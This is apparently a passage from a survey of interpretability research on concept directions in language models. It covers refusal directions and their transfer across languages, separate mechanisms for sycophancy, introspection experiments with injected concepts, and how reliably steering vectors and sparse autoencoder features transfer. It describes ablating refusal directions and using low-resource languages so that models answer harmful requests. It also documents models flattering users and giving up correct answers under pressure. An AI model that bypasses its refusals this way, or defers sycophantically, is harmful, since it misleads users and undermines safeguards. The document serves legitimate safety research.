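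Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They call two directions representationally independent if removing one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because later layers mix them, and some did fail in their experiments. They still found several directions that passed and influenced refusal, though each additional one had less influence than the last. Removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that the directions affect partly separate mechanisms.

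Refusal thus seems to involve more than one direction even when harm is the only reason for refusing, so the number of directions can't be taken as the number of reasons. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### The same requests in 14 languages

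Translating a request changes its language but keeps its topic and the reason for refusing it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They tested each language with 572 harmful prompts.

Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9 percent of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They apply the term loosely, counting Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen2.5-7B answered 21 percent of the harmful prompts in Thai. Yoruba is the only language they classify as misaligned.

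They then derived directions from English, German and Thai prompts and added them to three models. Each direction reduced the share of harmful requests that the models answered to almost zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the English direction lowered the share from 58 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Experiments that removed the directions also showed transfer between languages.

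The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which helps explain the transfer. But harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues think this is why the models refuse less reliably in those languages. A model could have the same refusal direction in Korean as in English, yet a harmful Korean request might not move its activations far enough along that direction for it to refuse.

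### Correcting for a high starting rate

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study (one with little text and few tools for training models). In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answered 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, about a quarter in Belarusian, and around nine tenths in Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the effect of adding the English refusal direction.

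| Language | Harmful requests answered before | After | Drop | Drop as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Judged by the drop alone, the English direction worked about twice as well in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian. But the Belarusian rate started at 0.24 and couldn't have fallen any further than that. A fairer measure divides the drop by the largest drop possible:

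(before − after) / before

By this measure, the direction eliminated nearly all harmful answers in Belarusian and about half in the other two languages. The drop for Yoruba, from 58 to 28 percent, was also about half, though in a different model. The corrected scores for Bashkir and Tajik are practically equal, so the slightly higher final rate in Tajik is not evidence that the direction works less well there.

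Probe scores have the same problem with floors and ceilings. When the starting rate is very low, even the corrected score depends on a handful of prompts. Gemma-2-9B answered 0.4 percent of Wang and colleagues' English prompts, or about 2 of 572, and changing one of those replies would move the corrected score by half.

Ivanova applied a similar correction to experiments that removed refusal, where a model that already answers most harmful requests has little room to answer more. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had seemed to work on both languages because the model answered most harmful requests in those languages even without the intervention. After the correction, these directions had no reliable effect on any language, including their own. The Belarusian direction worked on all four languages, though only weakly on Bashkir.

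This asymmetry may come from the concept set. Finding a refusal direction requires examples that the model refuses, and in Bashkir and Tajik it refuses very few harmful requests, so the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts will contain little about refusal. The results of adding the English direction show that the model can still refuse in these languages, but these prompts are poorly suited to finding out how. The Bashkir direction was also nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used and matched it better at later layers, so comparing them only at that layer makes them look less related than they are.

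Ivanova concludes that universality is graded, with good transfer where the model already refuses fairly reliably and partial transfer where it doesn't. The corrected scores fit this, but they come from one model and three new languages, and one of those, Belarusian, is closely related to Russian, which the model probably knows well. Poor comprehension could produce the same pattern. If the machine translation drops the harmful part of a Bashkir request, or the model doesn't understand that part, answering the request isn't really a failure to refuse. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations and was least confident about Bashkir. Asking the model to translate each prompt back into English, and counting only the prompts it understood, would help separate the two explanations.

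Both language studies also tested adding a direction only on harmful requests. In Joad and colleagues' English experiments, this kind of addition made models refuse most harmless requests as well. A drop from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir shows that the English direction can cause refusals in that language, but a direction that made the model refuse a random half of all requests would produce nearly the same drop.

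## Is sycophancy one thing inside a model?

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several ways of pleasing a user at the expense of a good answer. A model may agree that 18 − 12 is 5 because the user believes it, give up a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", echo the user's politics, or call an ordinary question brilliant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also includes endorsing what users did in personal conflicts and failing to question how they frame requests for advice. If one tendency to please caused all of these behaviors, a single direction might be enough to detect or suppress them.

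Early steering work treated sycophancy as one behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) derived a sycophancy vector from multiple-choice questions about politics and language-processing research. They appended the letter of either the sycophantic answer or the other answer, and averaged the difference in activations at that letter. Adding the vector to Llama 2 7B Chat made it call eating only dessert "a great idea". The vector had little effect on multiple-choice questions, however. In the 13B model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.56 when they subtracted the vector, but it also fell, to 0.60, when they added it. The dessert example suggests that the vector transfers to other opinions, but it is no evidence about flattery or agreement with false claims.

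### Separating agreement from praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and praise share a direction. They also distinguished agreeing with a false claim from agreeing with a true one.

| | User says 18 − 12 = 6 | User says 18 − 12 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer repeats the claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Answer contradicts the claim | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

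They built nine datasets of this form, one on arithmetic and eight adapted from Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. They added praise such as "That was such an insightful question" to some answers, and introduced the user as a professor so that praise for a simple sum would be clearly excessive.

A model may repeat a false claim only because it can't produce the correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions the model answered reliably when the prompt contained no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and appear in at least 80 percent of 50 samples.

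The direction for each behaviour was the difference between the mean activation on examples with that behaviour and the mean on all other examples. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, then partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both in all layers, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

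They then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour over all layers, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
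| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Steering was quite selective. Removing one behaviour's directions from the activations also made that behaviour undetectable in later layers but left the others detectable. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours have separate representations that researchers can steer independently.

### Agreement plus truth

For praise, the conclusion is plausible. For the two kinds of agreement, a simpler explanation fits the same results. Suppose the model has one signal for whether an answer agrees with the user, of size a, and another for whether the answer is true, of size t. Genuine agreement then sits at (a, t) and sycophantic agreement at (a, −t), while correct and incorrect disagreement sit at (−a, t) and (−a, −t). If all four cases are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to (a, −t) and the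 direction for genuine agreement to (a, t). Their cosine similarity is

(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This formula also described the effect of negation on truth probes. A cosine of 0.99 means the truth signal is about 7 percent as large as the agreement signal, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is about 93 percent as large. The two directions would separate simply because the model computes whether the answer is true after it has represented the agreement.

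This also predicts the selective steering. Adding (a, −t) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards false answers. When the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, both pushes favour 5. When the user says 6, the pushes roughly cancel, so genuine agreement hardly changes. The experiments therefore rule out a single agreement signal, but they don't show that the model has a mechanism specific to sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. One could test this by deriving a truth direction from answers to questions without a user opinion, then removing it. If the two agreement directions lined up again, the division would be between true and false answers.

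Another reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the answers. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on these filtered questions, so the directions describe sycophantic text that the model read rather than its own decisions to give in. The difference may matter because ordinary truth probes largely miss the sycophantic lies that models tell on their own.

Two harder benchmarks partly address this. On questions from SycophancyEval that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3 percent and changed genuine agreement by 0.2 points. SYCON-Bench applies pressure over several turns without an explicit claim. Steering towards sycophancy made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement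 direction. The model also changed its position 0.14 more times, but the genuine-agreement direction produced nearly as large an increase, 0.10. The effects are small. Vennemeyer and colleagues also derived the SYCON-Bench directions from that benchmark's own responses, so the experiment repeats the method in a new setting but doesn't test whether the original directions transfer.

### Testing both sides of a question

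A vector meant to reduce sycophancy can also make a model less willing to agree with the truth. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. On seven topics it usually agreed with both sides, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Testing only one side would have produced false positives. For example, the model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse about as often, so it seems to have had a stable preference.

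Buchan derived a vector from the difference between activations before agreement and before disagreement. Steering with it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 percent, from a starting rate of 93 percent. It also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent, from a starting rate of 96 percent. The vector evidently captures agreement in general, although steering reduces some kinds of agreement much more than others. How readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic predicted the effect of steering, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

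These results are compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' selective steering because the two studies used different contrasts. Comparing all agreement with all disagreement gives roughly (a, 0) in the example above, and subtracting this vector makes every kind of agreement less likely. Comparing sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, gives (a, −t). Whether subtracting a "sycophancy vector" also reduces genuine agreement depends on whether its concept set includes genuine agreement as a negative example.

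Buchan also compared the main directions of variation in the model's activations for the two kinds of agreement. Their overlap was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, about half the 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Buchan takes this to mean that the model distinguishes sycophantic from factual agreement internally. But the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as pets and seasons, while the factual ones included vaccines and the moon landing. This difference in subject could explain the result even if the model represented agreement identically in both groups, so a fairer comparison would hold the subject fixed.

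The behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt. Agreement on the sycophantic topics was 93 percent with the casual prompt, 5 percent with a neutral one and 2 percent when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. With the neutral prompt there was almost no sycophancy to remove, yet steering still lowered agreement with correct facts from 100 to 70 percent. These results come from one model, and the same method barely worked on Mistral-7B, where sycophantic agreement fell from 96 to 85 percent.

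### Facts and opinions in two models

Researchers can define two forms of sycophancy even if the model doesn't distinguish them. To check whether it does, they can test whether a direction that separates giving in from standing firm in one form also does so in the other. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran this test on false claims and opinions in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant objects, and the user replies with a stock phrase such as "No, that's false." The model then writes its own answer and either gives in or holds its position. The table shows AUROCs for probes on these answers.

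| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| False claims | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | False claims | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Steering gave the same result. In Gemma, the vectors for the two forms had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each was about as effective on the other form as on its own. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, while the vector from false claims changed it by 19. The division between facts and opinions therefore seems to matter in Llama but hardly at all in Gemma.

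Gemma's probes may transfer well simply because they pick up on the wording of its answers. A classifier that saw only the words of those answers scored 0.97 on false claims and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the probes. Gemma often gives in with phrases like "You're right to push back", which could help a probe trained on one form of sycophancy work on the other. Baez and colleagues didn't report how well the word classifier transfers, so there is no baseline for judging the probes' transfer. Llama's poor transfer is also ambiguous, since the two forms may share a direction that each probe missed.

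Baez and colleagues also trained probes to tell the two forms apart, and these scored at least 0.99 in both models, including Gemma, where a single direction seems to serve both forms. Probes can therefore distinguish two forms of sycophancy almost perfectly even when the model handles both in the same way.

### Modes that come from the prompt

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) drew on personality psychology to define three modes of sycophancy in advance: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B a different persona prompt for each mode and ran it on 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe identified the mode perfectly, while a language model reading the answers was right only 57.8 percent of the time.

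Jain and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has distinct internal modes. But each mode had its own persona, set by a system prompt, and the activations would differ between prompts however the model processed them. The researchers then removed the personas and used situations written to invite each mode. A new probe identified the mode with 96.7 percent accuracy, though the texts of these situations also differ by mode. Probes trained with personas transferred poorly to the new situations until the researchers subtracted a constant shift caused by the personas, after which they reached 81.7 percent accuracy at layer 22.

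Their interventions provide better evidence, and they point more towards a common mechanism. All three modes shared a dominant direction and used largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Removing the directions specific to a mode had less than 7 percent of the effect on the output that removing the whole layer had. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the modes' separability may reflect regularities in the text of the situations. The division into three modes is therefore mainly the researchers' own, and there is only weak evidence that the model's processing is divided the same way.

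The kind of pressure also mattered. Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophantic answers, and moral arguments the fewest, in every mode.

### A division found by intervention

The clearest evidence of a division within the model comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on science questions that it answered correctly alone but incorrectly when the user named a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the run without the user's opinion, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. A small set of heads in early layers had a large effect. Using probes, they found that these heads carried the answer the user had named. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions asked without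 an opinion.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with other kinds of prompt, each time comparing the ten most important early heads with the original ten.

| How the user exerts pressure | Heads in common | Correlation over early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open-ended question | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Names a wrong answer after the model has replied | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Describes a wrong answer without using its words | 8 of 10 | 0.86 |
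| Only asks "Are you sure?" | 4 of 10 | 0.27 |

The researchers chose the four conditions, but the method didn't force the first three to resemble the original or the last one to differ. "I believe the answer is (B)" and "Are you sure?" can follow the same correct answer and the same objection, so a difference in topic can't explain the result. Several heads that mattered only for "Are you sure?" encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. The separation is only partial, because the two sets of ten heads had four in common. Two random sets of ten from several hundred early heads would usually have none in common, so the overlap suggests some shared mechanism.

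Two behaviours can use the same attention heads without sharing a direction, because one head can write different vectors on different inputs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that agreement with opinions uses many of the same heads as factual tasks, but that the vectors these heads write for opinions are nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with cosines below 0.14. Comparing heads and comparing directions can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether two behaviours are the same.

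*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) covers only the "Are you sure?" form of sycophancy, in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream detected examples of giving in with 99.6 percent accuracy. Those examples contained phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", so wording may account for much of that score. Wording may also help explain why the result differs from the null result of Aamir and Bin Adil, who looked for a direction just before the second answer.

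Genadi and colleagues derived steering interventions from TruthfulQA and measured the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. In Gemma, steering along the residual-stream direction barely changed this share, from 40.7 to 41.2 percent, while steering selected attention heads reduced it to 34.4 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering attention heads reduced it from 51.7 to 25.0 percent. They also tried the interventions on two other question sets, where the benefit was uneven. In Gemma, the share fell from 52.0 to 44.4 percent on one set, slightly more than on TruthfulQA, but only from 52.4 to 51.5 percent on the other. In Llama, it fell by about 5 and 7 points, far less than on TruthfulQA.

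### Why reducing one form may leave another

Steering with a vector αv changes a behaviour that depends on direction w by α(v · w), to a first approximation. If v comes from examples of one form of sycophancy and another form depends on a nearly perpendicular w, steering hardly changes that other form. Vennemeyer and colleagues found roughly this when they steered agreement and measured praise. Similarly, ablating the heads that carry a named answer could leave much of the response to "Are you sure?" intact, because that question contains no answer.

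Steering a model towards one concept can also fail to change a behaviour that seems closely related. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with an existing direction for truthful answers. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it abandoned a correct answer.

Using a separate vector for each form of sycophancy can reduce it more than one combined vector does. Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama to 11 percent for false claims and 14 percent for opinions with a combined vector. With separate vectors, the rates fell to 9 and 7 percent, and the answers stayed about as coherent. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing the relevant forms in advance.

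The angle between two vectors doesn't show whether they affect the same form of sycophancy, though. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models on questions where the user states a philosophical opinion. They compared ready-made vectors for playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate with a sycophancy vector built by Panickssery and colleagues' method. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. Yet they reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer, measured in log-probability, 68 percent as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B.

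These percentages depend on the measure. The average role vector reduced how often the model chose the sycophantic answer slightly more than the sycophancy vector did in Gemma (9.2 against 8.9 points), but clearly less in Qwen (13.0 against 20.9). In Qwen, random vectors also had more than a third of the sycophancy vector's effect on log-probability on average, so part of the similarity there may have nothing to do with skepticism or sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues did not systematically test praise or free-form answers, so the role vectors may reduce only agreement with stated opinions.

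All of these studies assume that deferring to a user is a distinct category for the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that agreeing with a user's false claim is part of a broader tendency to revise answers based on whatever is in the context. They attached the same wrong answer to different sources and found that four recent models followed a credible outside source far more often than the user. The user's claim had about the same influence when only an independent grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the models were seeking the user's approval. However, the user did have more influence than a neutral third party.

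In smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues found a tiny group of weights that supports sycophancy and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights, so this is good evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

A low sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model resists suggestions from any source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 percent, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered deference to both users and credible sources, so a developer who measured only deference to users would have counted some rejections of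 correct suggestions as an improvement.

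## How much do results depend on which concepts and examples were chosen?

The same doubts apply to findings about many other concepts, and two studies raised them before the current work on chatbots. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons (individual coordinates of an activation) in BERT's last layer respond to. They ran large sets of sentences through the model and read the ten that activated a neuron most strongly. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

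Two annotators both found a pattern in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most for 20 of 25 BERT neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions, so a clear pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron differs from a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Each dataset has different clusters, and across four datasets a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

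Some structure carried over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose for 27 percent of the word-neuron pairs tested on novels and 23 percent of those tested on Wikipedia. About 6 percent of pairs showed the same trend in both, roughly twice as many as one would expect if the two datasets were unrelated.

In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that recognises scenes in photographs (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*). They explained the network twice, each time with a different collection of labelled images. A standard method for naming neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. It named neuron 239 "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The network's "hockey arena" predictions appeared to depend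 on grandstands, goals and ice rinks when explained with the first collection, and on playthings and roads when explained with the second.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also derived a vector for each of 32 concepts from each collection. The vectors worked well on their own collections, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The neuron names are stronger evidence, because vectors with a low cosine similarity can still transfer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied a skin-cancer classifier and found that changing only the negative examples for a concept could substantially change what its vector meant.

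### Five hundred injected concepts

The clearest recent case is a set of experiments on whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. The researcher derives a vector for a concept such as bread, adds it to the activations while the model runs, and asks the model whether it detects an "injected thought" and what the thought is about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and stresses that the models usually fail.

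An average detection rate of 20 percent could mean that a model detects each concept about one time in five, or that it always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest. These possibilities support very different claims about generality, and only the results for individual concepts can distinguish them.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether Gemma3-27B could detect injected concepts, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 450 others from 20 categories, with 100 trials per concept. The model detected the injection in 38.2 percent of trials on average, with a median of 30 percent, and never reported an injection when there was none. Detection rates for individual concepts ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63. Garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions were among the easiest. The concepts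 it never detected included pillows, silk and mirrors as well as irony and karma, so abstractness alone doesn't explain the failures.

Suppose a researcher had tested only ten of the 500 concepts, chosen at random. The chance of missing all 63 undetected ones is

(437/500) × (436/499) × … × (428/491) ≈ 0.26

About one in four such researchers would therefore see no complete failures and might conclude that the model can detect any concept at least occasionally. With 50 random concepts, the chance of including none of the 63 complete failures drops below one in a thousand.

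The average would also be unreliable. The researchers divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32 percent of the time and 258 that it detected less often. In one experiment, the two groups' average detection rates started at about 66 and 9 percent. With that gap, the average over ten random concepts has a standard error of at least 9 percentage points, so a result anywhere from 20 to 56 percent would be unsurprising. Running more trials on the same ten concepts would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of concepts.

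At least some of the differences between concepts are systematic. The prompt numbers each trial, and when the researchers changed the number, the ranking of concepts stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88. The concept vectors predicted 44 percent of the variation in detection rates.

A concept that the model never detects may still engage the same mechanism. The researchers traced detection to "gate" features, which push the model towards answering "No", and to a large number of earlier features that suppress the gates after an injection. They ablated the earlier features for the most important gate and six example concepts. The gate's activation roughly doubled both for trees, which the model detected 97 percent of the time, and for monuments, which it never detected. Injecting monuments therefore also seems to suppress the gate, but not enough to change the answer. The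 mechanism could be general even though the model detects only some concepts, but six concepts are a small sample.

### Other concept lists and other controls

Two other studies used very different numbers of concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts, and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested nine.

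| Study | Concepts | Model | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | 50 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Detecting and naming the concept | About 20% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 500 | Gemma3-27B | Detecting an injection | 38% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 821 | Qwen3-235B | Detecting an injection | 4–54%, depending on the layer |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 821 | Llama 3.1 405B | Detecting an injection | 4–32%, depending on the layer |
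| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 9 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probability of answering "yes" | 0.3–40%, with and without an explanatory document |

These rates are not directly comparable because Lindsey's measure is stricter. Gemma named the right concept in roughly half to two thirds of the trials in which it detected an injection, so its 38 percent would be around 18 to 25 percent by Lindsey's measure. That is close to Claude's rate, but the concept lists differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

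The studies also disagree about whether models can identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect something unusual but can't reliably access its content. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75 percent of the time. If a test includes "apple" among its concepts, this default guess would be scored as a correct identification whenever "apple" is the right answer.

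Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the end. With the best of 24 prompts, it identified programming 99.9 percent of the time, death 89 percent and truth 86 percent, but never cats or bread. If they had tested only concepts like cats and bread, the researchers would have found no ability to identify them. The results don't necessarily contradict Lederman and Mahowald's, because the list removed "apple" as a possible answer and the model may need much less information to choose among nine options than to name a concept unaided.

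The choice of control questions also affects results. These questions test whether injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no such effect on questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 26 percentage points, compared with up to 39 points for the question about injection. Using only the obvious questions would have made the effect look more specific to introspection than it is.

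Lederman and Mahowald chose controls that more closely resemble the original question. They asked the model whether *another* model had received an injected thought, and at many layers it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it rarely answered "yes" about another model, Qwen claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" 16 percent of the time when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still detected injections into itself more often in those settings, so the controls don't explain the whole effect.

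The prompt affected the results even more than the controls did. Adding a document about how a model might notice an injection raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered "yes" after an injection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, so a prompt that makes the ability visible in one model can obscure it in another.

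### Steering vectors that work on half the inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found similar unevenness in steering. They derived a separate vector for each of 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. For each question, they steered at seven strengths and measured how much the model preferred the answer that showed the target behaviour. They called the slope of this preference against steering strength the question's steerability. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

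In several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope, which an average can hide. If 55 percent of the questions have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, which looks like a moderately effective vector.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that the target answer was (A) as often as (B), which keeps a vector from just pointing towards one letter. The vectors still worked better when the target answer was (A) in some datasets and when it was (B) in others.

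How steerable a behaviour was depended more on the dataset than on the model. The datasets' steerability in Llama-2-7b-Chat and their steerability in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat had a rank correlation of 0.77. This limits what researchers can learn from the common check of repeating an experiment in a second model. A researcher who happened to choose an easily steered behaviour would probably get a good result in both models, and might conclude that steering works in general when the results are evidence only about that behaviour.

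Changing the prompt reduced the vectors' effectiveness less. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, though somewhat less well on average. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and the changed prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred slightly better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it otherwise wouldn't.

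*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering vectors work more reliably when the activation differences they average point in similar directions. For each pair of examples, let dᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative one, and let the steering vector v be the average of these differences. The paper measures their agreement as the average of cos(dᵢ, v). For example, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0) and have an agreement of 0.71. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same vector, but their agreement is only 0.32, because most of each difference is in the second coordinate, which cancels in the average. How well the positive and negative activations separate also predicted reliability.

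Both measures come from the examples used to derive the vector, so they can't show whether it will work in a domain that those examples leave out. They can help identify a concept set that mixes several different things, which would make steering unreliable even on similar inputs.

### Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better?

Sparse autoencoders learn features without labelled examples, but probes trained on those features can still depend on which examples a researcher chose. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such probes on 113 classification datasets, using only the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Eight of the datasets also had test sets with a shift, such as a different language, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On these, the feature probes often did worse than ordinary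 logistic regression on the activations.

In one of the eight tasks, a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences was tested on sentences in another language. The most relevant of the probe's eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the test sentences by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a logical-entailment task. On a third task, identifying politicians, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Irrelevant features therefore explain some of the failures but not all.

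In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features for "answerability" transfer. These features indicate whether the model could answer a question. The researchers searched for them on SQuAD, where a question is answerable if the accompanying passage contains the answer. The best single features in a Gemma 2 model were about 80 percent accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90 percent for a linear probe.

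Transfer to four other datasets was inconsistent. Several features and the linear probe worked well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On questions about the age of a named person, either a celebrity or someone unknown, a few features did considerably better than chance, while the linear probe did badly.

Searching the other datasets directly turned up good features at an earlier layer for the equations, the yes-or-no questions and the celebrities, but these were different from the features found on SQuAD. A researcher's choice of dataset therefore partly determines which feature gets labeled "answerability", just as the labels of the refusal features changed with the prompts. Combining more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets, so adding features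 from one domain did not remove the need to search in a second.

### Measuring more than one concept

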